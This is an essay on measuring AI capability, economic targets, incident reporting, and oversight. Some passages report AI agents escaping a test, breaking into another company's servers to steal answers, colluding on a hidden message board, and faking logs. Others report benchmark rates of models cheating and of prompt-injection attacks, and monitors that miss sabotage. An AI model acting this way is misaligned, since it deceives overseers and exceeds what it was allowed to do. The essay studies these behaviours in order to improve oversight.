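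METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. It times people on software tasks and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could manage tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could manage 12-hour tasks. But METR's confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that it reliably failed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that newer models were improving fast and that their progress was becoming harder to measure.

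The tasks are also neater than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Evidence from real projects supports part of this criticism. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

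Companies can instead measure success on work they needed to do anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, compared with 23 percent in March. Averages hide large differences between types of work. In one breakdown, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers.

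Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. There is a gap, since OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, eight months after METR had estimated that an earlier model could do the same on tasks of 12 hours. But OpenAI's tasks differ in kind from METR's, and a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress. For a government that wants to know how much work AI can take over this year, the success rate on real tasks is the better indicator, though only the company can produce it.

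### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made public a more basic measure, pretraining loss. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04.

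OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The typical probability of the right token rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and spending on compute, and a smaller part to AI's own contribution.

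Loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Companies then train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for solving problems and can greatly improve them without changing their loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The comparison below comes from that reply, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

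| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Going by loss alone, GPT-4.5 is the strongest of the four models, but o1 and o3 both score higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly concludes from OpenAI's chart that nearly all of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, because the two models had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

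Comparing the losses of different companies' models is also difficult, because companies split text into different tokens and test on different data. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, at a loss of 0.819, with OpenAI's models only because they use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, small improvements in loss may accompany large improvements in ability.

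### Canada's targets

Canada has built its strategy around measures like these. Its headline targets include raising business adoption from 12 to 60 percent by 2034, adding nearly C$200 billion to GDP and helping to create up to 250,000 jobs. The table compares these targets with what the strategy offers on safety, displacement and trust. Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| Subject | Present figure in the strategy | Target |
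|---|---|---|
| Business adoption | 12 percent | 60 percent by 2034 |
| Output | Forecast productivity gains of 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year without the strategy | 3 percent more GDP, "nearly $200 billion" |
| Jobs | 150,000 jobs directly tied to AI | Up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 |
| Safety | No rate of harm | No number for harm; $50 million for the AI Safety Institute |
| Displacement | No count of jobs lost | No number; a promise to track effects on work |
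| Trust | 42nd of 47 countries | No number |

The growth targets are less clear than they seem. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion, so 3 percent of it is about $100 billion, but the target of nearly $200 billion would be 3 percent of an economy twice that size. The government may have added up several years of gains or used a projection of a much larger future economy, but the list of outcomes gives no date for this target. It is also unclear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. The forecast of 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, which excludes the strategy's effects, would compound to between 2.4 and 9.1 percent over eight years, so Canada could reach the 3 percent target even if the strategy did nothing.

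The jobs figure appears as "up to" 250,000 in the list of outcomes and as "over" 250,000 in a later chapter. Both count only new jobs, so the government could meet its target even if AI removed more jobs than it created.

The 12 percent adoption figure covers companies that used AI to produce goods or services, whereas the chapter on adoption promises that 60 percent of businesses "will have adopted AI tools", which could be a much easier test to meet. Nearly half of smaller companies' owners have already tried generative AI, so a single survey with a looser question might bring Canada most of the way to 60 percent.

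The government calls trust the "north star" of its strategy, and there are good baselines for measuring it. 34 percent of Canadians think AI benefits society, 36 percent think it does harm, and half see it as a threat to humanity. The government sets no target for changing these figures. It has a decent reason not to target trust alone, because officials can raise trust by advertising, and people who trust an unsafe system are worse off than people who don't. A trust figure should therefore be paired with a safety figure, but the strategy has no measure of how often AI harms people.

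In the strategy's chapter on safety, the government promises new privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Two of the adoption programmes have $500 million each. The amounts alone don't prove neglect, since a law can cost much less than a subsidy. But a minister reporting on the strategy in 2034 will have no agreed way to tell whether Canadians are safer, though they will be able to tell whether adoption reached 60 percent.

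One of the strategy's own examples offers a better model for its indicators. CHARTWatch, an AI system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, monitors patients' data and warns staff hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on. The government has also promised measurable targets for its first "AI mission", a $200 million programme to improve health, so its indicators may get better.

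### The critics' case and the replies

A long-standing complaint about growth figures is that they count activity instead of benefit. Simon Kuznets, the economist who led the first official estimates of American national income, warned in 1934 that a nation's welfare can hardly be inferred from such figures. The AI industry offers a recent example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is large but far short of eightfold, presumably because people write less valuable code when code is easier to write.

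Defenders of activity counts reply that they allow comparison across sectors. A fall in unexpected deaths can show whether AI helps a hospital ward, but it can't be used to compare a ward with a farm or a bank. Adoption rates allow that comparison, and governments can track them every year. This is a good reason to collect the figures but a weaker reason to set targets for them, as a Canadian survey suggests. In it, 78 percent of the companies that haven't adopted AI said they don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this a "translation problem" and plans to explain the benefits better. It may be right about many of these companies, but some have probably judged their own business correctly, and a 60 percent target still counts them as failures.

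One partial remedy is to ask users what they would give up. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month. That figure measures activity. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. This is still an opinion, but it is about value, and a survey of ordinary companies could include a similar question.

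Critics also object that aggregate figures hide who loses. Canada's government acknowledges that AI will disrupt some female-dominated sectors early, and effects may also differ by age, but GDP and total job figures show neither. The usual reply is that growth pays for help to those who lose. If AI added $100 billion a year to Canadian output and governments took a third of it in tax, roughly their present share, they would collect $33 billion a year, or 660 times the sum set aside for the AI Safety Institute.

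The reply depends on governments actually spending the money that way. Economists have long distinguished changes whose winners could compensate the losers from changes whose winners actually do so, and GDP is the same in both cases. Timing matters too, since a translator who loses work this year can't live on tax revenue that arrives in 2034. So the reply works only for a government that also publishes how much compensation it pays and to whom.

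The objection about risk is more serious, because it concerns harms that no compensation could repair. Suppose that AI adds $100 billion a year to output but also brings a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs $3 trillion, about a year of Canadian output. The expected loss is $30 billion a year, so the expected net gain is $70 billion. GDP would include the full $100 billion every year until the disaster, and afterwards it would also include spending on rebuilding. If the yearly chance were 4 percent, the expected loss would be $120 billion, and AI would make the country poorer on average even while GDP showed a gain.

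Nobody knows the right percentage to subtract for risk. Some economists would rather leave risk out than use an invented number, but that has the same effect as assuming the risk is zero. A government could publish the growth figure next to the break-even risk, which in this example is about 3.3 percent a year, and let people argue about whether the true risk is higher or lower.

The best answer to the critics on risk is that caution harms people too. If CHARTWatch caused the fall in deaths, then each year of delay would mean about 260 avoidable deaths across hospitals that together see 1,000 unexpected deaths a year. A rule that delayed such systems would do serious harm, though it is uncertain whether rules really slow useful systems down. The argument also supports growth figures less than it seems to, because a patient who survives a night on the ward adds almost nothing to GDP, and the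 adoption rate rises by the same amount whether a hospital buys CHARTWatch or a tool for writing newsletters. People who worry about delayed benefits should want to count those benefits directly, just as people who worry about risk should want to count harms.

Another objection is that growth and capability figures measure how fast AI is advancing but not whether the advances are beneficial or harmful. A point on a capability index counts the same whether a model got better at diagnosing illness or at breaking into computers. Pretraining loss is even less specific. OpenAI links losses below 0.8 to new abilities in both mathematics and cybersecurity, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that it was not clear in advance that those abilities would appear at those levels. He proposes using loss to set limits that companies would agree not to cross until they can monitor their models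 better. A ministry of industry could therefore count a fall in loss as a success while a safety institute treats it as a warning.

Supporters of growth can reply that general ability is useful nearly everywhere and that governments have a poor record of picking winners. They have a point about pretraining, where even the developers can't predict what they will get. But people choose directions later, when they decide what to build with a model, and those choices can be measured. Canada's health mission is one such choice, and so is how a company divides its staff. OpenAI reports that the working time documented for safety and alignment research grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Hours worked show where the effort went, though they don't measure results.

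### Headline estimates

The remaining criticism is that headline estimates go further than the evidence supports, and here the critics have the better case. *Measuring up*, a May 2026 briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examines claims about AI and productivity in the public sector. Eichler (2026) writes in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* that a single productivity estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds, reshape workforce plans and lock in a choice of technology for years. Yet most of the studies behind such estimates look narrowly at time or cost savings.

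The institute also identifies reasons why the published evidence may lean towards good news, which Digital Watch summarises in *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*. Positive findings often get more attention than null or contradictory ones, and AI companies fund studies, supply the tools or publish their own reports. The Copilot trials fit the first reason, because a minister promoted the 26-minute figure, the most flattering result. They fit the second less well, because government departments ran the evaluations and published the disappointing results themselves.

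The briefing recommends that researchers report ranges instead of single numbers, explain their methods openly and run longer studies. It also calls for departments to build measurement into AI projects from the start and to track service quality, error rates, staff well-being and citizens' satisfaction. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* adds that researchers should combine several methods and accept that a tool's effect depends on where people use it. The Copilot evaluations support the second point, since the tool helped with writing but slowed down other work.

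Ministers can fairly answer that they have to decide now. Parker (2026) notes in *Measuring up*, an article about the institute's research, that British productivity has been low for at least two decades, so a tool that might raise it is a high priority. Waiting for complete evidence would amount to betting that the gain is zero. But ministers could still act on estimates given as ranges. For Copilot, a range based on the three evaluations might run from no gain in output to a saving of about 6 percent of the working day. A department could compare that with the price of a licence and decide to buy it for people who write a lot.

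The government has not adopted this style. Two weeks after the briefing came out, a minister cited potential gains from AI of "up to £45 billion per year" in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). Up to £36 billion of this would come from simplifying and automating services. The estimate has no lower limit, so a reader can't tell whether a gain of £5 billion would be a surprise. Better evidence may come from an independent pilot study of AI's effect on common work tasks, described in the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work*. The study aims to use a representative sample of British workers instead of volunteers.

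### Counting well-being instead

If growth figures fall short because they are only a proxy for better lives, a government could ask people about their lives directly. The usual survey question asks how satisfied people are with their life on a scale from 0 to 10. One point on that scale for one person for one year is a well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. Since 2021, British Treasury guidance has valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare gains in well-being with costs. Other measures are broader, such as the flourishing questionnaire that Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed in 2017. It asks about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

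Well-being measures largely address the complaint about activity, since a newsletter tool that nobody needs will not improve anyone's life. The broader questionnaires also give some information about direction. For example, an AI companion might make its users more satisfied while they see less of their friends, and separate questions about relationships could reveal this.

Measures of life satisfaction do less to answer the other objections. Suppose that, for one year, AI raises life satisfaction by half a point for 2 million people and lowers it by two points for 400,000 people who lose their jobs. The gain is 1 million WELLBYs and the loss is 800,000, so the total shows a modest success and, as average income would, hides the severe harm to the people who lost their jobs. These measures also leave out risk, because people can be very satisfied in the year before a catastrophe, particularly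 if they don't know it is coming.

National well-being is also a coarse measure for judging a single policy. If a policy raises the satisfaction of 5 percent of adults by half a point, the national average moves by 0.025. Answers typically vary by about 2 points from person to person, so a survey would need about 49,000 people in each of two years to detect the change. Even then, the cause might be a mild winter or a fall in mortgage rates. Adoption figures are much more sensitive, which may be one reason ministers prefer them.

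Well-being is a more useful measure on a smaller scale. The Department for Work and Pensions asked about job satisfaction in its Copilot evaluation and estimated that users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale. Measures of minutes saved or output per hour would have missed this medium-sized benefit. The result has the same weakness as the 19-minute estimate, because the department did not assign licences at random and had no earlier figures. Happier people may have been more likely to get a licence.

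Surveys of workers also miss people who have already lost their jobs to AI. Canada's strategy, for example, cites an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, in which 80 percent said that AI had improved their performance. Users were also much more likely to report gains in job satisfaction and health. An evaluator could avoid this gap by listing the participants before the tool arrives and following all of them, including those who leave. This would cost more than surveying the current staff, but the people who left are the ones whose well-being is most likely to have fallen.

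## Measuring safety and human control

Canada's strategy sets no figure for how often AI harms people. A government that wanted one would probably start by counting incidents, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. The paper offers a working definition, which it does not present as ready for use, that includes both events that caused harm and near misses that could have.

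### Counts, rates and severity

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in one year and 20 incidents occur, each injuring one person. The next year they use it 30 million times and 30 such incidents occur. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen from 2 per million uses to 1. The rate better measures how safe each use is. The count still matters, because 30 injured people need more care than 20, and a government is accountable for the total.

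The fall in the rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two years had been equally safe, the first year, with a quarter of the uses, would have had about a quarter of the 50 incidents. The probability of it having 20 or more would have been less than 2 percent.

The rate of serious incidents can rise while the overall rate falls. If one of the first year's incidents was serious and six of the second year's were, the rate of serious incidents doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2 per million uses, even though the overall rate halved. But seven events are too few to be sure that the underlying risk rose. If both years were equally safe, the first would still get none or one of the seven about 45 percent of the time. The incidents people care about most usually have the least data, so it helps to publish the count for each level of severity and let readers see how few of the most severe incidents there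 were.

The choice of denominator also matters, because one "use" might be a question to a chatbot or an agent's twelve-hour project, which has many more chances for something to go wrong. Hours of operation would be a fairer denominator for agents, but usually only the companies have such figures.

People also report only some of what goes wrong. Suppose an AI product harms 100 people in one year and 30 of the cases reach a public database. The next year it harms 80 people, but the government has opened a simple reporting website, and 48 cases reach the database. The database shows a 60 percent rise even though harm fell by a fifth. A similar increase in reporting may explain part of the rise in the real databases between 2024 and 2025.

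An evaluator can look for signs that a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting rather than greater harm. Deaths are hard to overlook, so a rise in total reports while deaths hold steady suggests better reporting. A fall in the average severity of reports also suggests this, since a new website mostly brings in minor cases. The surest method is to recheck a random sample of the system's decisions, as the benefits office did with its refusals.

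*Toward AI epidemiology* makes a similar case for scoring routine interactions, because incident databases hold only events visible enough for someone to report after the fact. The paper's precedent is cholesterol testing. Early tests had so much error that researchers could not validly compare populations until the US Centers for Disease Control set a common reference method, which over 500 laboratories came to use. Counts of AI incidents, like the early cholesterol tests, are not yet standardized enough for valid comparison.

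### What the reporting laws collect

A law can remove some of the error by requiring the same companies to report the same kinds of event every year. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting. Its sponsor built on the Californian law, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

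Few events qualify as critical safety incidents in California. The National Law Review lists theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone. It also lists harm from a catastrophic risk and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls. A California Assembly analysis puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

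A case in the summer of 2026 showed how much this leaves out. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up in secret, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing in August, an official from the emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's category of deceptive behaviour applies only outside an evaluation, and nobody was physically hurt. The law did not cover similar cases at Anthropic and Meta either.

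The best-known AI incident of the year will probably be missing from California's official count. No official data exist yet. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests, and the emergency office won't begin publishing anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the first summary reports no incidents, readers won't know whether the models were safe, the reporting threshold was high or companies failed to report incidents.

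ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies' disclosures also vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described formal response plans at OpenAI but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

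California is reconsidering what developers must report. OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how developers should report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy and lists fuller incident reports to government among the things California still needs.

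A wider definition would be an improvement, but it would also make the count jump in its first year. The emergency office could avoid a false alarm by publishing the figure under both definitions for a while. It could also ask how many uses or hours each company's reports cover. Reports now have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use, which is not enough to calculate a rate. Once New York's law is in force, a single incident may appear in both states' figures, so adding them would count it twice.

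### Harms too rare to count

For the worst harms the count will almost always be zero, and it is possible to work out how little a zero proves. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same chance p of causing a disaster. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left is the solution of

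(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If no disaster occurs in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of disaster per trial is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a disaster, the true chance per trial could still be as high as about 3 percent.

If each trial is a year, the bound is nearly useless. Five years without an event rule out only yearly chances above 45 percent (the 3/n shortcut gives 60 percent, because it is inaccurate for small n). Showing that the yearly chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 such years.

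Even if we count uses instead of years, a clean record can't rule out frequent disasters. Ten million uses without a disaster put the upper bound at 3 in 10 million per use, which still allows 30 disasters a day if people use the system 100 million times a day. The calculation also assumes that uses are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not act independently, and it isn't obvious whether they count as one incident or 700. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the probability of a disaster changes and a clean record partly reflects systems that nobody uses any more.

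Near misses provide more data than disasters do. Suppose that about one in 200 escapes from a test environment would lead to a serious disaster. If there are 40 escapes one year and 10 the next, the expected number of disasters falls from 0.2 to 0.05. There would most likely be no disasters in either year, but the drop in escapes is far too large to be due to chance. However, nobody has measured the one-in-200 ratio, and it would rise as escaped models became more capable, so an evaluator who kept using the old ratio would underestimate the risk. Companies may also stop reporting near misses if they are punished for doing so.

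Experts can directly estimate the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a disaster that has not yet happened. Governments that want to set a ceiling on that rate will need such estimates anyway. But a few years without a disaster do little to settle disagreements between experts. An expert whose belief is equivalent to having seen one disaster in 100 years would estimate the rate at 1 percent a year. After five more years without a disaster, that estimate would fall to one in 105, or 0.95 percent. An expert who started from one disaster in 10 years would move to one in 15, or 6.7 percent. Both would have updated correctly, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of seven.

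A government could learn which of two experts to trust by asking both to forecast events more common than catastrophes, such as the number of escapes in the next six months, and scoring their answers. Someone who forecasts escapes well may not be good at forecasting catastrophes, but this test is still better than choosing by reputation. It would also give people who use the experts' estimates some idea of how much error to expect.

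### Testing models for bad behaviour

Evaluators can test a model before an incident occurs by giving it an opportunity to misbehave and seeing what it does. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 tests. One covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

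The models rank differently on another test, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two other Google models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Attackers succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 percent. A ministry that bought a model for its cheating score could easily end up with one that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

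Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, which makes its own models, but Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection gives some reassurance that the collaboration did not bias the tests in Nvidia's favor.

Even the best cheating rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the goal should be close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that meets 100 chances has a 55 percent chance of taking at least one. The scenarios are designed to tempt a model, though, and ordinary tasks presumably do so less often. The sample of 25 scenarios is also small. By the same bound as before, a model that behaved perfectly in all of them could still cheat in about 11 percent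 of the situations they were meant to represent.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety released another test, CheatBench, in October 2026, and it gives different cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, while Gemini and Grok were at 75 and 78 percent. Both tests put Claude models near the honest end and models from Google and xAI near the other, so the rough order seems fairly trustworthy, but the percentages are not, since Opus 5.5 cheats almost three times as often on one test as on the other. The results probably depend a great deal on which temptations the tests' creators chose. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep a model honest.

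Published cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating evaluators detect. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to read all the reasoning and actions of the models it tested, and it calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool flagged, but warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected, not how the models behave in absolute terms. Better detection, like better incident reporting, can therefore raise the published rate even when models cheat less. If the true cheating rate falls from 20 to 15 percent while the share of cases the monitor catches rises from 60 to 90 percent, the published rate rises from 12 to 13.5 percent. Evaluators can avoid this misleading increase by running the new monitor on the old records as well.

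### Safety scores that follow capability

Even an accurate, honestly run test can be no help to a government that wants to know whether faster progress has reduced safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. Its title refers to the practice it warns about, presenting gains in capability as advances in safety.

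They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. That single sum captured about 71 percent of all the variation, so it served as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

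1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, which means the safety test mostly repeats the capability ranking.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, correlated with the general capability score at 78.7 percent, more strongly than capability benchmarks typically do with each other. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, correlated with it at 62.1 percent. Researchers were using both as measures of alignment, which means how well a model does what people want.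 Both also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent respectively. A company could therefore expect to improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

Safety benchmarks whose scores rise with capability still measure a real benefit, since more capable models make fewer careless mistakes, which helps patients and taxpayers. But these benchmarks can't show a minister whether a year of rapid development came at the expense of safety, because their scores would rise either way. Detecting that conflict requires a measure that can fall while capability rises.

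When a safety benchmark correlates with capability, evaluators can compare each model's score with the score its capability predicts. If models of a certain ability usually score 70 and a new one scores 74, safety work might explain the 4-point difference. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. A test that gave random scores, for example, would have a correlation of about zero.

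The models in that study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now long out of date, and its percentages apply only to models of that period. Later tests have mostly moved towards behaviour that does not improve automatically with ability. In a 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, and the organisers found little connection between a model's security and its size or capability, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Well-known models also score very differently on CheatBench, which comes from the centre that led the safetywashing study. This suggests that how a company trains its model matters more than how able the model is, though nobody has shown this properly.

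Danger can grow even when the score on such a test stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. If the cheating rate stays at 4 percent while agents get three times as many chances to cheat and each success does twice the damage, expected harm is six times higher. A safety institute should therefore publish the amount of use and the likely damage alongside the rate.

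### Measures of control over AI research

Low incident and cheating rates don't show that anybody could step in if things went wrong. That ability may be hardest to keep inside the AI companies, where AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for this. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. They are most interested in the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

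Automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can help with the checking. But they also produce far more work to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes in code.

The capital share of research spending is the easiest of the metrics to calculate. It is the cost of computing divided by the total cost of research, including salaries. If a company spends $6 billion on computing out of $8 billion, the share is 75 percent. A rising share may mean that machines are replacing researchers. But if chip prices rose by half and nothing else changed, the company would spend $9 billion out of $11 billion, and its share would rise to 82 percent without any more automation. A larger training run would have a similar effect. The capital share is useful as a prompt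 for further investigation, but it does not directly measure control.

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to sort what researchers do on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Time spent on review is a direct measure of oversight, but it has to be compared with the amount of work to review. If researchers spend 500 hours a month reviewing 1,000 AI-written changes, and a year later spend 1,000 hours a month on 8,000 changes, total review time has doubled but the time per change has fallen from 30 minutes to seven and a half. That might still be enough if automatic checks are good, which is why Chan and colleagues also want companies to record what share of AI-made work turns out to have defects and how much review it had received.

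Subversion incidents are attempts by an AI system to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or putting a hidden weakness into code. For each one, a company would record what the system tried to do, how staff caught it, how much damage it could have caused and whether it looked deliberate or more like a misunderstanding, which is often difficult to tell. The count will also miss some incidents that a system tries to hide.

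Companies could estimate how much misbehavior they miss with another of the proposed metrics. They would instruct a model to misbehave in a copy of their working environment and measure how often their monitors detect it. If the monitors catch 80 percent of these staged attempts and the company logs 40 real ones, the true number may be about 50. That estimate would be too low if real attempts are subtler than staged ones.

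The table gives Chan and colleagues' March 2026 judgments of how feasible some of the metrics are and how much progress anyone had made on them.

| Metric | Feasibility | State of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | High | Companies have the accounts but still need to calculate and report the share |
| Staff surveys on AI use | High | Anthropic has published answers from one |
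| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Companies already set permissions but need to compile them |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Somebody still has to build the tracking software |
| Subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Some companies are building the monitoring |
| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | Companies still need to define the decisions and design a survey |

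Since then, OpenAI has published figures on working time by research area, and Anthropic has published a one-week estimate of its safety compute. These are partial versions of two of the 14 metrics, and neither shows how much time people spent checking what AI had done. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the summaries are confidential.

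Companies have reason to keep data on compute and major decisions secret, since it could help rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But companies would be measuring themselves, and one that feared regulation could understate its automation. Many of the metrics also lag behind events. A company might automate nearly everything except choosing the direction of research and see little acceleration. If it then automated that too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly moved.

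### Whether people can stop a system

Newsom's September order also covers a kill switch, a means of shutting an AI system down. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to keep one. Checking whether a company has a kill switch measures an output, but it doesn't show whether the switch works. A company could measure that by running drills and recording the time from the order to stop until the last copy of the system has halted.

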